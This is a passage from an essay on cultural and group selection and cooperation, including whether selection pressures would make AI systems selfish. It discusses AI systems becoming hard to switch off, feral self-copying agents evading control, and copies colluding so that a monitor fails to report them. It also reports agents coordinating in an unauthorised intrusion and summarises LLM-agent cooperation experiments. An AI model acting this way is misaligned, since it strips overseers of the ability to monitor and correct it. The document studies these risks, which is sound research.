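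The researchers divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres wide. In their simulation, every farming square starts as an independent state and loses ultrasocial traits much more easily than it gains them. A state's power is 1 plus a term that grows with its size and its average number of these traits. An attack succeeds with probability

(attacker's power − defender's power)/(attacker's power + defender's power)

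and always fails if the attacker is weaker. A state with power 3 therefore has an even chance of taking a square from a state with power 1. Mountains help the defender. Conquerors sometimes impose their own traits on a captured square, and military technology makes this likelier. The technology stands for chariots, cavalry and related inventions, so it starts along the edge of the Eurasian steppe and spreads outward.

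Turchin and colleagues compared the model's results with maps of every large state between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, then switched off parts of it.

| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Elevation has no effect | 48% |
| Military technology does not help conquerors impose their traits | 16% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |

The fit is impressive for such a simple model, and it clearly depends on the steppe. But much of the fit may be due to geography. In a separate statistical analysis, the same researchers predicted 42% of the variation from distance to the steppe, the history of farming and elevation, without simulating any wars.

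Thomas (2014) objected in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* that the model's labels are more specific than its rules. "Ultrasocial traits" could be any asset that gives a region power, and "warfare" could be any process by which territory expands, including migration and colonisation. Turchin and colleagues replied that their traits, unlike ordinary assets, benefit the whole state while burdening its parts. But the simulation represents that burden only as a tendency to lose the traits, and many useful assets are also hard to keep.

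Thomas also wanted the model tested against a rival in which complex societies spread outward from Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and northern China. Turchin replied that in his model these regions start out like all the others and become early centres through geography and war, and he invited Thomas to build the rival model and see whether it did as well. Thomas considered elevation a poor measure of how easy land is to defend. The researchers replied that elevation was not a strong predictor of where empires arose. However, removing it from their model lowers the fit from 65% to 48%.

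Later work partly met the demand for alternatives. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations against a global historical database. The best-supported combination was rising farm productivity and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, finds the Inca empire hard to explain this way, since llamas do little to account for its size. He also mentions a simulation by James Bennett that closely reproduced the Old World pattern with few parameters and almost no cultural detail. If a model can do that, a good fit is weak evidence about which norms war favoured. Military pressure probably helped to create large states, but it is less certain that it did so by selecting for cooperation.

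### Peace inside larger groups

Defenders of the optimistic reply can accept much of this history and argue that it led to greater peace. In a public debate described in *Is war creative*, Turchin argued that war took people from villages to huge states and ultimately made their lives more peaceful. The opposing side held that war was an unfortunate side effect and that other processes built complex societies. Choi and Bowles suggest that the share of deaths caused by war may have been ten times as high among early humans as among Europeans in the twentieth century, despite two world wars. The comparison relies on the disputed prehistoric data, but the early estimate could be considerably too high and still show a decline.

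Larger units reduce violence most directly by turning former enemies into fellow members. They don't necessarily treat the remaining outsiders better. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, examined 73 societies and found little or no sign that a society's size or centralisation was related to how indiscriminately it killed enemies. Peace within these units may also depend on force. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, a critique of Turchin's later work, presents the state as both a constructive and a coercive institution.

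### A group with no rivals

If groups kept merging until one covered the world, there would be no outsiders left to fight, but selection between groups would also stop. The between-group term in Price's equation compares groups, so with a single group it is zero. Selection within the group would continue and may favour corrupt officials or factions that exploit everyone else. Punishment could suppress them, but it could equally protect a cruel norm. A badly run world state would have no rivals that could defeat it in war or take in people who wanted to leave.

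A similar problem arises before any world state exists, whenever the benefits of cooperation are global. Suppose that each of 200 states can pay 1 to create a benefit of 50, which all 200 share equally. If everyone pays, each state gains 49. But a state's own payment returns only 0.25 to it, so it does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Assortment can't help, because defectors receive as much of the benefit as cooperators, which makes r zero. For example, states can't exclude a polluter from the benefits of a stable climate. The same applies to safety from an AI system dangerous enough to kill everyone. The remaining option is to change the payoffs by other means, such as trade sanctions, rewards or bargains over something else.

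Networks offer a partial answer, because clustering still helps cooperators in games with many players. Imagine people on a ring, each of whom runs a project with their nearest neighbours on both sides, so that every project has g members. A cooperator pays 1 into each project it belongs to, and each project multiplies the payments by M and divides them equally. In randomly formed groups, cooperation spreads only if M exceeds g. On a large ring where neighbours compete to fill a dead individual's place, and the game has only a small effect on fitness, the condition becomes

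M > g²/(2g − 1).

Clustering lowers the value that M must exceed from 3 to 1.8 for projects of three, and from 101 to about 51 for projects of 101. This roughly halves the requirement in large groups, but it still rises with group size. If the whole population shares one project, clustering has no effect because a cooperator's neighbours gain no more than anyone else. Networks may therefore help with a shared fishery or river, but not with a benefit that reaches everyone equally.

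Catastrophes are harder still, because selection corrects a mistake only after some groups have made it and others have survived. Suppose half of a large number of independent societies are careless, with a 1.5% chance of destroying themselves in each generation, while the careful half have a 0.5% chance. If survivors resettle the empty places, careful societies would make up about 73% of the total, on average, after 100 generations. A single careless world society would have a 78% chance of destroying itself over the same period, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Having many societies doesn't help if the disaster crosses borders, since an engineered plague would kill people in careful societies too.

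### Hanson and cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, that cultures now compete too little. He argues that humanity once lived in many small peasant cultures, and that famine, disease and war regularly eliminated those with harmful norms. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few large and similar cultures. Wealth and peace let these cultures persist even when their norms work badly, while social movements and fashion change the norms quickly. He calls the result cultural drift, after the random genetic changes that accumulate when selection is weak.

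Hanson thinks cultural selection still acts on firms and technologies, which compete hard within each large culture. He worries about the norms and values that a whole culture shares, because they can't be tested against alternatives when nearly everybody holds them. His main example is the fall in birth rates across rich societies. If it continues, he expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace much of today's dominant culture.

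Birth rates are a debatable test of whether a culture is going wrong. Many people have fewer children because they value education, careers or freedom, and a norm that lowers a culture's population may still serve its members well. Hanson's standard is whether a culture can sustain itself, so a return to stronger selection would favor whatever helps cultures survive and spread. In the past that may have included parochial altruism. Someone who fears the erosion of values could therefore see stronger selection as another cause of it.

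Yet Hanson's worry and the objection about a single world group both assume that a society's norms keep working only while worse norms cause some societies to fail or to copy others. Selection among many rival societies can correct bad norms, but it may do so through conquest. If there is only one society, or a few that all think alike, conquest becomes rarer and the correction weakens. Peaceful competition for migrants and imitators would ease this dilemma if societies stayed different enough to offer a choice, though it would not supply global public goods.

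The premise is too strong if people can recognise a harmful norm and change it before any society fails. They sometimes do. Makers of cathode-ray tubes, for example, agreed to shrink their industry together. Such foresight matters most when there would be no recovering from a first failure, but in those cases people can't rely on selection to test whether their foresight was sound.

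## Whether the conditions for cooperation hold among AI systems

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection may come to matter more than human foresight in shaping how AI systems behave, even though people design and train them. He also argued that selection will tend to produce systems that act against human interests. He accepts that AI systems may cooperate with one another, but he thinks the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature would leave humans out. If so, the fourth premise of the optimistic reply could be true without benefiting people.

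### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. They vary, because companies, armies and individual users want different things from them. Features carry over from one version to the next, because developers adapt older models and reuse architectures and data even when they train a new model from scratch. Some systems also spread faster than others, because people use, copy or imitate them more.

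His second premise is that competition may make selection the dominant force in AI development. A company that checks all its AI's decisions works more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and after months without an error the checks look like a waste of money. If AI systems then design their successors, people will have even less say, and many generations of AI could pass in the time it takes to raise one child. Hendrycks thinks developers have been giving up control for decades. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in the 2010s, played better, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not foreseen.

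Hendrycks's third premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. A system is also more likely to persist if it is hard to switch off, perhaps because a power grid depends on it or its users have grown fond of it.

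Extra options are an advantage only under some conditions. If a crime brings in 10 but carries a one-in-five chance of a fine of 100, an agent that commits it loses 10 on average. An agent that calculates correctly will refrain, so it does no better than one that never breaks the law. It may do worse if customers can tell the two apart and prefer the law-abiding agent. The argument that extra options are an advantage is therefore strongest where detection is unlikely and customers can't tell the agents apart.

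In the extreme case, some AI systems could edit their own values. Hendrycks expects that systems that cared only about spreading would displace the rest, until no other values remained. Scott Alexander's essay describes the same erosion of values among rats.

Highly intelligent systems might work out that harming people is wrong, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if moral claims can be true, reason can discover the true ones, those are good for humans, and systems that know them also act on them. For example, a system convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with machines that use less space and energy. He has more hope for training incentives, institutions and a kind of artificial conscience, all of which people would have to build deliberately.

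### Breeders and wild selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that domestic dogs meet them too. The conditions don't specify who or what decides which variants reproduce. In the wild, animals that put themselves first usually leave more offspring. Dogs that attack people often leave none, because people kill them or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. People also control which AI systems reproduce, by deciding which to develop, release and withdraw. If developers reject systems that show signs of selfishness, selfishness lowers a system's fitness.

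AI development also differs from ordinary evolution in that companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can make large planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selection by people gives no general reason to expect systems that seek power for themselves. They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

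They answer the point about competition with examples from other industries. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and governments require it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. But an air crash kills the airline's own customers, everyone hears about it, and engineers can learn from it. Harm from AI may fall on people who never bought the product, and the worst accidents might leave no survivors to learn from them.

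Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, since it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity. Yet they also say that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. Breeders who select for one trait also get any others linked to it, such as aggression when they select the hens that lay the most eggs.

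*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced such a side effect in AI agents. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different prompts (standing instructions), answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote.

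An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round in the second market and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10%. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, although nobody had selected for wrong answers. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy ended at 67%, so rewriting the prompts did not cause the collapse by itself. The agents never learnt how the market paid them, which rules out a deliberate strategy. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that shorter answers tend to be less accurate. Few real customers would ignore wrong answers altogether. In other tasks, a harmful side effect may be harder to predict or notice.

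Deception would be an especially dangerous side effect, because a system that understood how people select might hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks set out to explain. Natural selection could produce such deception only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They allow that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way, so their reply is more about the cause of the danger than its size.

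### How close AI is to going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, blind selection could make them as selfish as he fears. Boudry and Friederich compare such systems to animals that "go feral" when they escape human control and choose their own mates. The exchange that followed in 2026 was largely about how close AI systems are to this point.

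Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. One of their examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a closed computer environment in which pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. Müller and his colleagues think some current research is moving towards ecosystem conditions, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of these agents have descendants.

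The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the group's main objection to the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape, whereas developers select for intelligence, which may help AI systems deceive people and evade control. Boudry answers that chess programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before, which supports his claim that ability does not bring a desire to escape. But a system that did try to escape could use skill at writing code and operating computers, unlike skill at chess.

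The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and alter. Müller and colleagues think that many users, hobbyists and competitors, each selecting for something different, resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and that differing aims among the people altering models make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous trait. This is reassuring about the typical system, but less so if one dangerous line can spread on its own.

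Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control such a line selects for the ability to evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a million is evasive, and each clean-up removes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only 90% of evasive ones. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises a hundredfold each time, so after three clean-ups the two are equally common.

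Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help to hunt feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite usually depends on its host, and an AI system that could maintain its own computers would not depend on people. It would be more like a competitor for electricity and land. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have the help of domesticated AI.

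In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A test of 10,000 trials would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time, but a system used a million times a day would fail that way about once a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that judging systems by their behaviour carries some risk, but points out that breeders always judged animals this way. He also supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

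The remaining disagreement is hard to settle without measurements. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a way to measure when an AI deployment's ability to evolve is great enough that regulators should intervene. Pilgrim and colleagues, who count Ramsey and Tao (2026) among those warning of uncontrolled AI evolution, observe that most of the arguments have been abstract.

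As long as people control which AI systems spread, a system benefits from helping people, because they keep and copy it. Its help is therefore not altruism in the evolutionary sense, and we don't need kinship or group selection to explain it. If people lose that control, something else will have to favour helping them for the behaviour to last.

### Copies as relatives

Relatedness (r) in Hamilton's rule has to concern the variant that selection acts on. Two running copies of a model share all their weights, the numbers the model learnt in training. If selection acted on the weights, the copies would be like clones, with an r of 1, and the rule would favour a copy that gave up something for any larger gain to another copy. But the agents in the arithmetic markets all ran the same model, and only their prompts competed. If some prompts had told agents to help others and some had told them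 not to, the shared weights would not have given the helpful prompts any advantage. Copies share a fate more fully when developers keep or replace a whole model, including everything that determines its behaviour.

Even close relatives gain nothing from helping one another if they compete only among themselves. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. Those agents could not have increased their line's share of the market by helping one another, because no other line was left. Kinship therefore favours cooperation among AI systems most when their line still competes with others.

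Copies would also have to recognise one another or interact mostly among themselves. Style is open to the same fraud as a green beard, because a rival can imitate it and anyone who can alter the model can remove the helpfulness while keeping the style. A cryptographic key is harder to forge, but it can only identify its holder, not show how the holder will behave.

Kinship gives AI systems no reason to help people. Hendrycks expects it to make them favour their own kind, and notes that humans treat cows badly despite being more closely related to cows than to any AI. Hamilton's rule favours helping when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but his conclusion does not depend on the mistake. If the relatedness between an AI system and a person is zero, no benefit to the person is large enough to satisfy the rule.

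Loyalty among copies could make AI systems harder to supervise. Honeybee workers have more reason to police one another when they are less closely related. If selection favoured AI systems that protect their own copies, a model that a company used to monitor copies of itself would have less reason to report them than any other monitor would.

### What people have to offer

Two AI systems that meet repeatedly and remember their earlier dealings can sustain cooperation, as any other players can. But many agents don't last long enough. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes systems that call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity that holds them together. An agent that disappears after one task can't receive a favour in return, but its owner can. Reciprocity is therefore more likely to develop between companies, or between agents that keep their memories,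 than between short-lived copies.

Cooperation between AI systems and people may be hard to sustain because people may have too little to offer in return. Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with people while the two are about equally capable, but to find little reason to do so later, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. The condition for cooperation in repeated play is wb ≥ c, where w is the chance of another meeting, b is what the person provides, and c is what the system gives up. If w is 0.9, b must be at least 1.11 times c. If another machine offers the same service on the same terms, b falls to what the person adds beyond what that machine would provide, which may be nothing.

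People could have something to offer even if machines were better at everything. An expert may gain by leaving a task to a slower worker and spending the time on something more valuable. Economists call this comparative advantage. But the gain from trade may be too small to pay for the person's food and housing. Trade also requires that the more powerful side be unable or unwilling to simply take what it wants.

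At present, people provide AI systems with computers and electricity, and decide which systems to run and copy. A system that stops being useful can lose all of this, so selection favors usefulness. This exchange is another description of the breeder's control. If that control failed, people would also lose the main thing they have to offer AI systems, so reciprocity would give them little extra protection.

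### Reputation when names are cheap

Reputation could work better among AI systems than among people in one respect. If a million copies of a model behave alike, anyone who has dealt with one copy knows something about all of them. A single record covering all the copies could therefore make enough of their reputations known to deter defection.

The same ease of copying makes it easy for an agent to take a new name. Suppose that others help newcomers, and that a cheat can drop its name after each encounter and buy a new one for f. The cheat receives b − f per encounter, while an honest agent that keeps its name receives b − c, so cheating is more profitable whenever f is less than c, the amount an agent gives up by helping. Raising the price of names or putting newcomers through a trial period solves this, but both also burden honest newcomers. Another remedy is to hold a lasting owner responsible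 for its agents. A company can also put a new model behind an old name, in which case the name's record describes the previous model.

People can use reputation too, by refusing to deal with companies whose systems have harmed someone. This works only to the extent that people can judge the results. Hendrycks warns that developers who reward a system for answers people believe are true may teach it to say what people expect to hear.

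Reputation also depends on whose opinion counts. A Turkana raider could steal cattle from other peoples and keep his good name at home. Likewise, if AI systems came to deal mainly with one another and judged each other only by how they treated other AI systems, one that cheated humans could keep a good reputation.

### Which groups compete

Selection between groups depends on what the groups are. In nature, groups such as hives and herds are often easy to identify. With AI, at least four kinds of unit compete at the same time, and each kind of competition rewards something different.

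| Competing unit | What persists or spreads | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Prompts, memories and tools | Outperforming other agents |
| Model line | Weights, data and training methods | Use by people and companies |
| Company | Routines, staff and products | Revenue and investment |
| State | Laws, industry and armed forces | Wealth and military strength |

Cooperation in one of these units can be defection in another. Agents that help one another hide their mistakes are cooperating with each other but harming the company that runs them, much as a tumour harms a body. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated in an unauthorised intrusion the month before. This is evidence that cooperation among AI systems does not necessarily serve people.

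Competition between companies could favour AI agents that work together very well if all of a company's agents run the same model under the same instructions and the company replaces any that deviate. There is then hardly any variation inside the company for selection to act on. Companies look like poor candidates for group selection by the earlier formula, b/c > 1 + n/m, because there are few of them (m) and each may run an enormous number of agents (n), but the formula assumes that defectors can spread inside a group. Competition between companies would have less effect if they copied one another's methods, because the groups would be more alike.

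Such agents would cooperate for the company's success, and people would belong to the group only to the extent that they contributed to that success. Hendrycks argues that groups of humans and AI systems will lose to groups of AI systems alone unless the humans add something. Companies still need customers and must obey the law, but the need for customers matters less if those customers are increasingly other machines, and the law depends on states.

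States compete as well, and the history of war suggests that this could favour AI systems that are loyal at home and hostile abroad. Citizens might benefit from that loyalty. In the past, states also had reason to look after their citizens because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But a state whose machines did most of the work and fighting could neglect its citizens without falling behind its rivals.

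## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers can test some of these conditions by letting populations of language-model agents play games and then copying the agents that earn the most. So far, cooperation has mostly lasted when agents play in pairs and remember what their partner did, and has mostly collapsed in large groups whose members can't tell one another apart.

### The donor game

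In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 10 units each to 12 agents running the same model and had them play 12 rounds. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, decided how much to give up. The recipient got twice that amount. Donors became recipients in the next round. The agents would end with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gave everything, because the total would grow by half in the first round and double in each of the next 11.

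Two agents never meet twice, so a donor can't expect a favour from the same partner later. But the donor sees how the recipient has recently treated others, so reputations can matter. After the last round, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations.

The results depended on the model. Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and ended up far richer than the others. Their strategies grew more elaborate, and some took into account the behavior of a recipient's earlier partners as well as the recipient's own. Agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and those running GPT-4o became less trusting. When agents could also pay to punish one another, only the Claude agents earned more. Runs with the same model also differed, depending on which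 strategies the first generation happened to write.

These models are now old, and the ranking has not lasted. A more lasting problem with the method is that new agents don't simply inherit a strategy. If a model tended to write strategies slightly more generous than those it had just read, generosity would rise over ten generations even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out such a bias, according to Pilgrim and colleagues, whose own experiment includes a check for it.

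### Separating selection from rewriting

Such a check has to separate the two terms of the Price equation. For single agents instead of groups, the first term is the effect of some agents leaving more copies than others, and the second is the average change between an agent and its copies. If survival is random, the first term is zero apart from chance, so any steady change must come from the copying.

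Pilgrim and colleagues used this logic in the arithmetic markets described in the previous section. Their neutral version had no payments. In each round they removed two of the twenty agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This replaced agents at least as fast as either market did. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, and the average answer grew from 310 tokens to 383. Neither change was statistically significant with only ten runs, but both suggest that a model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more elaborate.

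In the market that fined wrong answers, an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, significantly above the 67% in the neutral version, so selection contributed to the rise, but rewriting could account for about half of the rise. Answers also grew longer in this market, though not by significantly more than in the neutral version. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell to 10% even though selection had to overcome any drift towards elaborate prompts.

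Accuracy disappeared there because the market charged for length, and agents that wrote more also answered correctly more often. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral version, so it comes from the underlying model and not from selection. Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

This experiment is a small laboratory case of the erosion of values. Careful working, like the art of Scott Alexander's rats, used up a resource, and competitors that saved the resource did better. No agent decided to give up working carefully. But the agents never interacted, so the experiment cannot show whether selection would favour helping or cheating.

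### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation on a larger scale. They asked three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using the word altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial. The other half asked for a "Selfish" strategy, using the word individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. Each model then turned its own strategies into computer programs. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

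Every game lasts 20 rounds. A program learns how many others cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so it can't reward or punish anyone in particular. The three games pose different problems:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and everyone shares the total equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the players give up their unit, and otherwise the contributions are wasted.
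- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back, such as a forest. If everyone takes the larger harvest in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom picks a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users' programs play at least four games in randomly drawn groups. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random from the whole population, and may copy that user's model and attitude. This is payoff-biased imitation, the usual model of cultural selection. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is

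1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much more the other user earned. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and copies one who earned the maximum while it earned the minimum 73% of the time. Occasional random changes keep every type available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

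| Game | Group size | Collective users | Most common type | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) | 65% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) | 57% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) | 91% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) | 23% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) | 15% |

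In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. In the collective-risk game, welfare was 23%, close to the roughly 24% players would get if nobody ever contributed. In groups of four, Collective users remained common in two of the three games, and welfare was much higher in all three.

The public goods game also shows how selection can favour a type that does badly among its own kind. Groups entirely of Gemini's Selfish programs still did well, because these programs often began by cooperating. Groups mostly of GPT's Selfish programs earned close to the minimum. Yet in mixed groups of 64, users of GPT's Selfish programs came to outnumber users of Gemini's by 65% to 16%.

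### Whether this was group selection

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably kept Collective users common in groups of four. If half of all users are Collective, about one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of Collective users, but almost no groups of 64 do. If all-Collective groups earn much more than others, their members may be copied often enough to offset what Collective users lose in mixed groups.

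This experiment is a poor example of group selection because its groups form at random, last for one game and leave no descendant groups. Users also copy others from the whole population, so no group grows or shrinks. At most, this could be the weaker kind, in which individuals leave more copies because they happened to be in a good group.

Random groups rarely differ enough for even that to work. In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of four gives up 1 unit, which is doubled and split equally, so it gets back 0.5. Contributing therefore leaves it 0.5 worse off each round whatever the others do, and an occasional lucky grouping doesn't change the average. A program that always contributes should decline, as in the earlier example of random groups of ten.

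Other results in the study also count against the explanation. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 should have hurt Collective users, because it evens out lucky groupings. Their share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game. If selection had no effect, half of the users would be Collective, so 40% means selection worked against them even in small groups. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the Collective share fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common-pool game.

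Repeated play offers a simpler explanation. Many of the programs cooperate only if enough others did so in the last round. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's typical Collective programs were close to a rule that requires one of three other players to have cooperated, while Gemini's were closer to one that requires all three. In a group of four, each player is one of only three that the others respond to, so its cooperation can keep theirs going. In a group of 64, it is one of 63 and hardly affects anyone. A contributor also loses more in the large group, because its own share of the doubled unit is only 0.03. The experiment changed both the player's influence and its loss from contributing at the same time. Raising the multiplier in proportion to group size would keep that loss constant and help to separate the two effects.

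Another experiment seems to have come closer to full selection between groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes work from the same year by Luis Celiktemel and others, in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

### Pairs that remember each other

Cooperation does much better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players meet many times. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied a test designed by Willis et al. (2025) to four newer models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt. The first kind described the game directly, the second disguised it as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise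 and rewrite its first attempt.

The strategies then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. At each step, one of twelve agents reproduces, with a chance that depends on its payoff, and its copy replaces a random agent. This repeats until every agent has the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, starting with four agents of each attitude. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten combinations, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

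The payoffs explain why. With the direct prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 1.9 points a round against cooperative ones and 1.0 against each other. Its cooperative strategies averaged 1.9 against aggressive ones and almost 3.0 against each other, so they scored at least as well as the aggressive strategies against either kind of opponent. The cooperative strategies were not altruistic in the evolutionary sense, because matches of 1,000 rounds were long enough for them to retaliate. The neutral strategies also cooperated with one another nearly all the time, so aggressive agents were effectively outnumbered two to one.

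Less favourable conditions weakened the result. Aggressive agents won more often in all twelve combinations when each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. When they also began as eight of the twelve agents, they won between 52% and 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance. Without accidents, they won less often than chance in every combination, even when they began as the majority.

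Zúñiga Bolívar had also predicted that better reasoning would produce more effective aggression and so reduce the advantage of cooperating. The results only partly supported this. When models criticised and rewrote their strategies, aggressive ones did better relative to cooperative ones in all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive payoffs rose from 61% of cooperative payoffs to 91%. Aggressive agents that began as a majority then won 59% of runs without accidents, up from 12%. But with the other two kinds of prompt, the newer models' aggressive strategies were not consistently better than those of older models, and GPT-5.4 Mini's did worse than its predecessor's.

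The company behind a model predicted the outcome better than the model's generation did, though it is unclear why. Each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so apparent differences in attitude could be differences in programming skill. The two Google models differed widely from each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas the OpenAI model in the donor game had come last.

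### Selection under different rules

The same models can defect or cooperate depending on the rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a pricing game in which each player gains by undercutting the other. They told every model to maximise its own points. When the models played each game only once, the newer ones nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Earlier studies had linked defection to models trained to reason at length, but here models that answered without reasoning also defected.

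The researchers then added one rule at a time. Under repetition, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players change partners but see recent records. A mediator is a program that chooses moves for players who delegate to it, and a contract commits players to payments that depend on each player's moves. In theory, each of these rules can make cooperation the best choice for selfish players, although everyone defecting also remains stable.

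Tewolde and colleagues also applied the replicator equation to the results. They began with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of models with above-average payoffs. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Added rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
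| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not run |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not run |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

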